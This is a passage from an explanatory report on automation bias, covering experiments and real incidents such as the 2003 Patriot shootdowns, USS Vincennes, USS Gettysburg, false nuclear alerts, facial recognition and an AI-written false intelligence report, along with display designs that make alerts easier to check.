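The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, a net gain of five. If everyone had behaved the same way, an aid that failed on about 20% of events instead of 12% would have produced no net gain.

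However, a student who obeyed every instruction and never looked at the gauges would have scored 88, almost exactly what the students with the aid scored. Those students had accurate gauges but added almost nothing to what the aid could do alone. If they had also matched the unaided students on the 12 events where the aid failed, they would have scored about 95, so the gain did not require accepting all of the errors.

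The net gain also counts every event as equally important. If errors on the 12 events where the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. In surveillance, the events that software misses may well be the more dangerous ones. For example, an attacker who knows that a radar filters out slow objects can fly slowly to avoid detection.

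In other comparisons, too, people with an aid did better on average but worse when the aid failed. Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged dots more accurately with an aid than without one. In the life-support simulation, people without an aid did better than aided people on the one fault the aid got wrong.

On a long, quiet watch, unaided operators would probably do worse than Skitka's students, who had an event to respond to about every 40 seconds. An aid could therefore be more useful on such a watch than it was in the experiment, even if operators missed most of the events it didn't flag.

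## What do real incidents show about alerts and the data behind them?

Unlike experiments, even a long list of real incidents can't show how often operators go wrong, because investigations usually start from a failure. Nobody holds an inquiry when a crew studies a doubtful track for a few seconds and rightly leaves it alone. Incidents are still useful for showing how errors happen in service, where the cross-checking equipment may itself be broken and a crew may have only a minute to decide.

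### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

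The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The radar had detected a real object, a Tornado. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path and other characteristics matched the software's stored description of anti-radiation missiles. That description was broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world. The British board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

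As a cross-check, the battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the aircraft's transponder, but got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

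An unanswered query is weak evidence of an enemy when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If even 1% of friendly flights failed to answer, those flights would outnumber the missiles by more than 40 to 1. The board found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

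The Tornado's flight path made it look more suspicious than most silent aircraft, and the crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, says that Patriot crews could call up the past flight path of an unknown track. That might not have helped here, because the software's error came from the flight path itself.

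Waiting might have worked better, because the British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats and spent little time on recognising false alarms.

The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the classification software, the rules of engagement, the crew's isolation and the faulty transponder. The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

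On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Because the reports agreed, operators at all three places became more confident that they were tracking a missile.

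John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives a slightly different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He says that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The Patriot missile flew towards this track, switched on its seeker to look for the target, and found the F/A-18. The operators treated the second report as an independent judgement. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake.

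To prevent another accident after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile was launched. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

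An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. According to The Washington Post, Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Did the crew fire, or did the system?

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats but an operator has to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Published accounts disagree about which mode the batteries were in. An article in Breaking Defense, a military news site, says the Tornado's battery was in automatic mode, while FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news service, reported it was in "autonomous mode".

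The British summary uses "autonomous" to describe a battery operating without its normal links to headquarters. It does not name the firing mode, but it says the crew had a minute to decide and then launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic operation better than automatic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also says that in some of the 2003 incidents a person approved an engagement in semi-automatic mode.

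For the F/A-18, the evidence points to automatic fire. Hawley explains how the order to make the launchers ready became an order to shoot. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the command centre ordered a battery to "launch status" without following proper procedures. This is consistent with Hawley's account, though the article is a weak source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report. Most likely, then, a crew decided to fire at the Tornado, while the system fired at the F/A-18 after an order that was not meant as permission to shoot.

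The system's operating mode may not have mattered much to the outcome. The Patriot crew could have refused to fire on the Tornado, but nearly everything they knew about it came from the system that had misclassified it. Hawley argues that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### How often were Patriot's targets real?

The Patriot record is unusual because it includes successes. Nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged that Patriots had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. Patriots also shot down the two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Only about one coalition sortie in 20,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown, but mistakes made up a large share of engagements because real targets were so rare.

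The overall figure also combines two very different kinds of alert, those for ballistic missiles and those for anti-radiation missiles. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the Tornado appears to have been the only target that a Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile. A crew that trusted the system because of its record against ballistic missiles had no such record against anti-radiation missiles.

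These numbers cover only shots fired, and crews must have decided not to shoot at some false tracks. In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a witness named Riggs recalls that everyone in a command post was staring at their screens when a technician from the manufacturer burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. Riggs said that crews kept seeing false missile tracks, some where there was no object at all and others caused by friendly aircraft. Nobody has published a count of such tracks, so nobody can work out how often crews handled them correctly.

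Hawley traces part of the problem to the software for Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would be hostile, but Patriot watches lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, and it kept relying on it after what it saw as a success.

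After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That added a human check, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before the crew gets permission. The Patriots never fired again in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added false tracks to its training, along with more oversight of decisions to fire.

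### When the display is right and the crew is wrong

The US Navy's Aegis system combines radars, computers and missiles on warships. Much like the Army's Patriot, it can identify tracks, recommend targets or fire by itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services used these systems. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred people to make the decisions. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a track even when the software could do it alone.

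A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may not work properly. If a contact fails to answer, the manual tells the crew to get as many aircraft as possible to look at it, which is a good independent check. If there is too little time, the manual says they must assume the contact is an enemy, so a crew in a hurry still treats silence as evidence of an attack.

The Navy's preference for human judgement had already failed to prevent a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, and the crew mistook it for an attacking Iranian fighter. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

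Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's 1988 investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. One sailor had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others had called out that the airliner was descending, and the captain relied on these reports.

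The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. That was long enough to check whether the aircraft was climbing, but the large screens in front of the senior officers did not show altitude. Someone had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading while the ship manoeuvred and fired its guns. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, and Navy researchers later developed displays that made changes in altitude easier to see.

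Fogarty thought some of the crew had probably been misled by stress and by an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. Similarly, airline pilots in the simulator study remembered warning signs that had never appeared. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose crew had also tracked the airliner, decided that it was not a threat.

On the Vincennes, the information in the system was correct and the spoken reports were wrong, so more distrust of the automation would not have saved Flight 655. An operator told only to be sceptical would not know which source to doubt. The useful check was to compare the reports with two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart.

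### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made nearly the opposite mistake. The ship was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with missiles and drones. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser's crew fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

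The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later, which Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes in detail. The radar contacts were real aircraft, but the two main ways of telling friend from foe had been unreliable for weeks. IFF had a series of faults that the strike group had done little to fix. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, kept failing. On the night of the incident, it was down for about three hours and came back roughly two hours before the shooting.

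The sailors in the Gettysburg's combat information centre believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". A new watch had just taken over, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF fault, although they should have recognised the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points". The crew then identified one jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

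An unknown contact was more likely to be hostile that night than on most nights. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, and there were reports of more drones. A cruise missile can cripple a warship, so the crew had strong reason not to wait for certainty.

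Even so, the investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their conclusion that, given all the information available to the crew, his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low situational awareness and his team failed to help him regain it. They also faulted sailors at several levels for missing warning signs, not speaking up and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's systems.

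The published accounts don't make clear how many seconds the captain had to check the contact. But one check was possible well before any contact appeared. The outgoing watch could have told the incoming one that IFF was unreliable, and the new team would then have known that an aircraft without a friendly reply might still be friendly. Instead, the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An operator can't tell from an "unknown" label whether the aircraft failed to reply or the ship failed to receive the reply.

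Other people in the strike group had evidence that something was wrong. At 11:25 p.m. Universal Time, as the Gettysburg began firing, the group's legal officer noticed that what the ship's crew had called a cruise missile had tracks in blue, the colour for friendly forces. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

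Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the investigation also named "physiological and psychological factors" that may have made it harder for the sailors to understand what was happening. Fatigue after hours of combat could be one of them. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more emphasis on too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that a joint exercise had lasted only two days.

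The Navy's doctrine encouraged people to judge for themselves, but it could not give them the information they needed to do so. Those on the Gettysburg had faulty identification equipment and mistakenly believed that their own aircraft were back on deck. US F-15Es were also lost over Kuwait in March 2026, but comparing those losses with the Patriot and Gettysburg cases would require official findings on what the operators saw and had time to check.

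### False warnings of nuclear attack

The people who handled false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War had a few more minutes and, in the American cases, better ways to check. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD's staff contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have picked up a real one, and none had detected a launch. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

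The military responded while it was still checking the alert. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though without the president. These steps were minor compared with a nuclear launch and could be reversed. Commanders could therefore begin preparing while others looked for evidence, without having to choose between trusting the alert and ignoring it.

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number rose 18 seconds later. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then showed an attack by land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's command centre received a different warning. Bomber crews started their engines before the staff decided that the alert was false.

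Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the episode in a report later that year, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A failed computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment had put false numbers into messages to other command centres. These messages normally reported zero missiles, to show that the line was working, but the chip sometimes changed a zero to a two. The same fault produced another false alert three days later.

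In both years, staff could check the data at a point in the chain before the error. Neither the test data nor the failed chip had affected the radars and satellites, so calling the people who read them was an independent check. Looking again at the command centre's screens would not have helped. The Patriot crews in 2003 had no independent source they could easily check, because the system that classified the target also provided most of what they knew about it.

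The Soviet case of 26 September 1983 was harder because the mistake began with the sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engine flames.

Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that an American first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Staff watching the satellites' visual images could not see any launch, but the light made the images hard to read. Soviet ground radars might have settled the question, but only several minutes later, when any missiles would have come over the horizon.

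Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and he admitted that he had been far from certain. His reasoning still fits the base rates, since nuclear attacks are extremely rare and a five-missile attack was less likely than a large one. But it would not have helped in a real attack with an unusual plan, so it is much weaker evidence than a clear report from a separate sensor.

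### Echoes that never reached the screen

In all these cases, operators had to judge an alert or a track they could see. But filters can remove the evidence before anyone looks for it, as happened with American Airlines Flight 77. Hijackers seized the plane on 11 September 2001, turned it back towards Washington and switched off its transponder at 8:56 a.m.

Air traffic controllers usually follow aircraft by their transponder replies, while primary radar detects the echo from the aircraft itself. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that primary radar had detected Flight 77 after its transponder stopped replying, but controllers in Indianapolis could not see those echoes on their screens for eight minutes and 13 seconds. The Commission blamed the way the software processed the radar data and poor radar coverage in the area.

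The controller responsible for the flight looked for it along its planned route to the west and south-west, and found nothing. By 9:05 the echo was visible again to the east and stayed on Indianapolis's screens for about six minutes, but nobody there was looking in that direction. The controllers did not know about the other hijackings at first and thought the aircraft had crashed. Their managers did not tell other controllers to turn on their primary radar displays and join the search.

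The software hid the aircraft for the first eight minutes, but after that the controllers could have found it. A complete radar picture would have helped only if someone had searched the right part of it. At 9:32, controllers at Dulles airport, outside Washington, saw an unidentified primary echo moving east at high speed. The aircraft hit the Pentagon about five minutes later.

The Chinese balloon of 2023 led NORAD to filter out fewer weak radar returns. NORAD tracked that balloon, but its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said the command had failed to detect earlier ones and called this a gap in its awareness.

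Within days of shooting down the balloon on 4 February, US fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden said on 16 February that they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers. Besides the new filter settings, more attention and political pressure probably contributed to these detections.

Checking each object also took far more resources than looking at a screen. NORAD had to send fighters, and the pilots had trouble identifying something small and nearly stationary as they flew past at hundreds of miles an hour. For a slow object far from any airfield, the raw radar return may show little more than that something is there.

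## Do the same shortcuts appear with cameras, imagery and AI-written reports?

A camera picture usually shows much more than the radar return from a slow balloon, so an operator can often judge a camera alert at a glance. A radar image of the ground takes training to read, because vehicles appear on it as little more than bright patches. A written assessment can take the longest to check, since the reader may have to find and reread its sources. People still sometimes act on false camera alerts, even after someone has looked at the picture, which suggests that saving time is not the only reason they skip checks.

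### Boxes on radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture of the ground by combining radar echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested whether software could help people find a mobile missile launcher in such pictures. The 12 observers were volunteers from a US Air Force base who had never used radar operationally.

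Every picture contained the launcher, along with a truck that resembled it and a smaller van. Observers saw 180 pictures twice, once plain and once with four boxes around the spots that software rated most like the target. They clicked on whatever they thought was the launcher, and could switch the boxes off or choose something outside them.

On average, the boxes made no difference to accuracy or speed. Observers found the launcher in 79% of pictures and took about 5.5 seconds, with or without the boxes. But their confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale with the boxes.

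The average hides large differences between pictures. In a third of them, all four boxes were on background. In another third, boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and in the rest they marked all three vehicles. The table shows the results for all pictures and for the most cluttered site, which had scattered bushes and small pines. Times are for correct answers.

| What the boxes marked | Correct, all sites | Time, all sites | Correct, cluttered site | Time, cluttered site | Confidence, cluttered site |
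|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 s | 63% | 8.6 s | 3.1 |
| Background only | 71% | 8.3 s | 51% | 14.5 s | 2.5 |
| Launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s | 53% | 5.7 s | 4.3 |
| All three vehicles | 88% | 4.2 s | 82% | 4.4 s | 4.6 |

See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with boxes that miss every vehicle than with no boxes at all. That may well be true, but their comparison uses different sets of pictures. The figures without boxes are averages over all 180 pictures, and the pictures where the software failed may also have been harder for people. Some may have been easier, since on open ground observers found the launcher in every picture where the boxes had missed it, compared with 95% of pictures without boxes.

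The third row of the table is more worrying. At the cluttered site, observers answered about three seconds faster and felt much surer with boxes on the launcher and the truck than without them, but they were right less often. The boxes narrowed the search, but observers still had to tell two similar vehicles apart, and they may have done so less carefully. The researchers did not test this difference separately, so it could be partly chance.

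Each false mark also gives the observer another thing to examine. See and colleagues describe a 1986 simulation by Jauer and others in which people found 67% of targets without software, 90% with software that made one false mark per image, and 67% with software that made three.

### Arrows that point to the wrong object

A cue shortens the search, but the person still has to confirm that the marked object is the right one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) give a simple model of this in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. If there are n other objects and each takes T seconds to reject, an unaided search takes a + nT/2 seconds on average, where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue reduces this to a + T.

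In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, cues cut the average search from about ten seconds to five. They estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33. Confirming and responding therefore took up nearly all of the time in a cued search, so anyone who wanted to go faster still had to check less thoroughly.

In the newer experiment, 56 students wore a headset that added images to their view of a room. They studied a picture of a toy-block object for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar objects. They had no help on some trials, while on others the headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

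Half the students had cues that were always right. For the other 28, about one cue in six (17%) picked out a lookalike in a room that did not contain the real target. These students knew that the cues could be wrong and that "not present" was an allowed answer.

Without a cue, students were right about 65% of the time. With the arrow, they were right 89% of the time when it was correct but only 13% when it was wrong. Most of the errors with a wrong arrow were commission errors, in which students accepted the lookalike. The map had nearly the same effect. Students using the icon were right 80% of the time when it was correct and about 43% when it was wrong, although the paper also gives the second figure as 57%.

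The icon made checking easier because students could compare the object with its picture instead of with their memory of it. They also had to search the room themselves, and took longer than they did with no cue. Students with the arrow had almost no searching to do and seem to have stopped checking carefully. But they slowed down somewhat when the arrow was wrong, so some may have noticed a problem and followed the arrow anyway.

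Even so, the arrow gave slightly better results overall. With one cue in six wrong, students would be right about 76% of the time with the arrow and 74% with the icon. But if accepting a lookalike does more than 1.5 times as much harm as any other mistake, the icon is the better aid. A military user could reasonably choose the icon despite the delay, because a lookalike might be a friendly vehicle.

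Cues can also draw attention away from targets they do not mark. The US military has studied this since the 1990s. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. Warden and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. The helmet arrow helped them more than the handheld display when it was right and misled them more when it was wrong. It also made them more likely to miss dangerous targets that had no cue. An operator who carefully checks every marked object can still miss one that the software hasn't marked.

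### Matching faces in London

In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with those on a police watchlist and alerts an operator when two look alike. The operator sees both faces side by side, so a check takes only seconds.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's London trials and published their findings in 2019. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Operators dismissed 16 as not credible and judged the other 26 good enough to justify stopping someone. Officers lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

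Most of the people officers stopped after a human check were therefore the wrong ones. If all 16 dismissals were right, operators caught 16 of the 30 false matches, not counting the four people lost in the crowd. Fussey and Murray thought there was a presumption in favour of stopping people the software had matched.

Bias may not be the whole explanation, because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. David White and colleagues showed in 2015 that students made mistakes more than half the time when they looked for an adult in a shortlist produced by facial recognition software. Passport staff who used such software at work did no better, while specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. A quick look at two faces can therefore leave an operator with little basis for overruling the software.

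The software has since become far more accurate. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which it counted ten as false. An operator who accepted every alert would have been wrong only about once in 200. These are the police's own counts, and they leave out anyone on the watchlist whom the software missed. They are also little evidence of how well operators check alerts, because there are now far fewer false matches to catch.

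Even when false matches are rare, a person stopped because of one can find it hard to correct. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, near London Bridge after a false match. By his account, they held him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. If that is right, the officers were slow to accept evidence that was better than the camera's match.

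### A gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with an empty crisp packet in his pocket. Software that searches the school's camera feeds for guns issued an alert.

Omnilert, which supplies the software, said its own staff reviewed the image and passed it to the school system's safety team within seconds. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal, Katie Smith, did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found no weapon.

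Omnilert later called the alert a false positive but said the process had worked as intended. The safety team did check the alert quickly and correctly, but nobody made sure that everyone who had received the alert learned the result. A school can have good reason to call the police on weak evidence, because missing a gun could lead to many deaths. In this case, however, the people responsible for checking had already found that there was nothing to respond to.

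The company's reviewers had looked at the image too. They may have thought it showed a gun, or they may have passed it on so the school could decide. In either case, the people who received the image could assume a person had already confirmed that it showed a gun.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Checking a written assessment takes more work than looking at a picture, and a reader may not know that it needs checking. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions.

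According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the mistake began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went to the military.

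Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources who said the military moved to intercept the ship and two who said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says officials examined the report closely only shortly before the operation, and then discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

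One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Commanders seem to have treated the document as ordinary intelligence because it looked like it. A standard report normally means that an analyst has weighed the sources, so readers had reason to trust it more than a chatbot's answer. The format hid that the analyst had apparently not done this. A radar operator at least knows that an automated alert came from software.

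Reopening the sources would have been worthwhile even if it took hours. On the scale used earlier for the cost rule, suppose that boarding the wrong ship costs 10,000 and the check costs 100, or 20 times as much as a look at a radar screen. Checking first is then better unless the report is more than 99% likely to be right. Officials evidently had time to check, since they finished before anyone boarded.

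Nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through between the analyst and the boarding force, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. CNN's sources said the government had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information and that similar errors had occurred elsewhere. Several also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. These are impressions from people who had seen problems, and the sources gave no count of how many AI-assisted reports were right.

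### The school in Minab

People can also rely on an unchecked conclusion when no AI is involved. In 2026, a US missile strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor that the mistake was human, although many critics blamed AI. The report relies on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed.

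According to these sources, analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images of a Revolutionary Guard compound, including new walls and a separate entrance for the school. They also either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had built up over decades. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see anything odd, they can ask for software to compare new images with old ones, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so in this case.

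A recent photograph alone might not have raised any doubt, because a reviewer had to compare it with an older one to see that the walls were new. Naval officers in the 1951 radar experiment often missed turning aircraft for a similar reason. If the sources are right, the reviewers relied on an old list entry much as other people rely on an alert, and the safeguard came into use only if they already suspected something.

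Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people. That is plausible for comparing images, but nobody has published a test on the images from Minab. Someone would also have had to run the comparison and act on the result. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, spoke to Albergotti on the record, but his quoted remarks are about the balance between people and machines and the risk of relying too much on machine output. They do not support the claim about what went wrong at the school.

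The Pentagon's targeting software can now reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. If it doubles the number of targets while the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets half as much review time. A reviewer who compares old and new images of one target then has to neglect more of the others, even if the comparison takes no longer than before.

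## Which display designs make the underlying data cheaper to check?

Operators with more targets and no extra time can still check the data properly if each check takes less time, or if they can tell which targets need checking. Display designers have tried both approaches. Each design also gives operators something new to rely on, which can be wrong.

### Opening the returns behind an alert

The most direct design keeps the raw data on the screen. Radar video appears beneath the track symbols, so an operator can see whether there is an echo under a symbol and whether the sea around it is full of similar echoes. Another version shows only the tracks, and the operator can click one to see the radar returns around it.

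Cambridge Pixel's *Fusing Video and Radar Tracks in Multi-Sensor Military Security* argues for offering both processed and raw pictures. Tracks alone are simpler to read, but they are only as good as the rules that filter the data, so operators should also have the sensor data for "manual interpretation, verification or just reassurance". This recommendation comes from a supplier and is not a test result.

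Both versions save the operator from searching the screen or switching displays. That could matter a good deal, since a one-second delay made people in Gray's block-copying experiment look less often. The best evidence for easy access comes from the simulated chemical plant, where participants mostly stopped ignoring unreliable alarms once they could open an image of the container. But that image was always accurate, unlike many radar returns.

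A recording of recent sweeps could save more time than the click does. Waiting for four new sweeps takes about 40 seconds, while replaying the last four takes only a few seconds. When the APL team replayed radar video from the USS Mahan slowly, they found tracks that the ship's operators had missed.

A replay is limited as a check on an alert because it shows the same sweeps that triggered the alert. Echoes crossed the software's threshold on those sweeps, so they will appear in the replay whether they came from a boat or from waves. The operator can judge their shape and compare them with nearby clutter, but must wait for new sweeps to learn whether they persist.

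In rough weather, video beneath the tracks can fill the screen with clutter and make the symbols hard to read. The one-click version keeps the screen clean, but it does little to reveal a target that the software missed, because an operator has no reason to click on a patch of sea that looks empty.

### Grading alerts by the strength of the evidence

Sorkin and colleagues proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, while a likelihood alarm has at least two, so that strong evidence produces a red alarm and weaker evidence an amber warning. This helps operators decide which alerts to check, though it doesn't make any single check faster. Sorkin's team tested the idea on four people and found a benefit only when the participants were busy.

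Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in 2014, with 60 participants in a version of the chemical plant. Half had an ordinary alarm and half a graded one. Both systems issued 68 alerts for every 100 containers, but the graded system split its alerts into 16 alarms, of which 14 were right, and 52 much less reliable warnings. Half the participants in each group could also open a picture of the container, which showed 15 green marks if the container was good and 16 if it was faulty. The table shows how people responded.

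| Response | Ordinary alarm | Graded system: alarm | Graded system: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture available: repaired the container | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Picture available: repaired without looking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Picture available: looked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions when they didn't have the picture. When they had it, both groups made equally few, but those with the graded system got more of their other work done.

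These percentages imply about 63 checks per 100 containers with the ordinary alarm and 54 with the graded alarm. When the graded alarm went off, people repaired about ten containers without checking them, and about one of those repairs would have been a mistake. A mistake lost them two points and a completed order earned 1.5, so two extra orders were enough to make up for one mistake.

The benefit may be smaller when the raw data are ambiguous. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, people still had at least a 12% chance of error after checking. Checking improved decisions for people with an ordinary alarm but not for those with a graded one. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with the graded alarm had already learned enough from the grade, so they skipped the extra check. Radar operators may be in a similar position.

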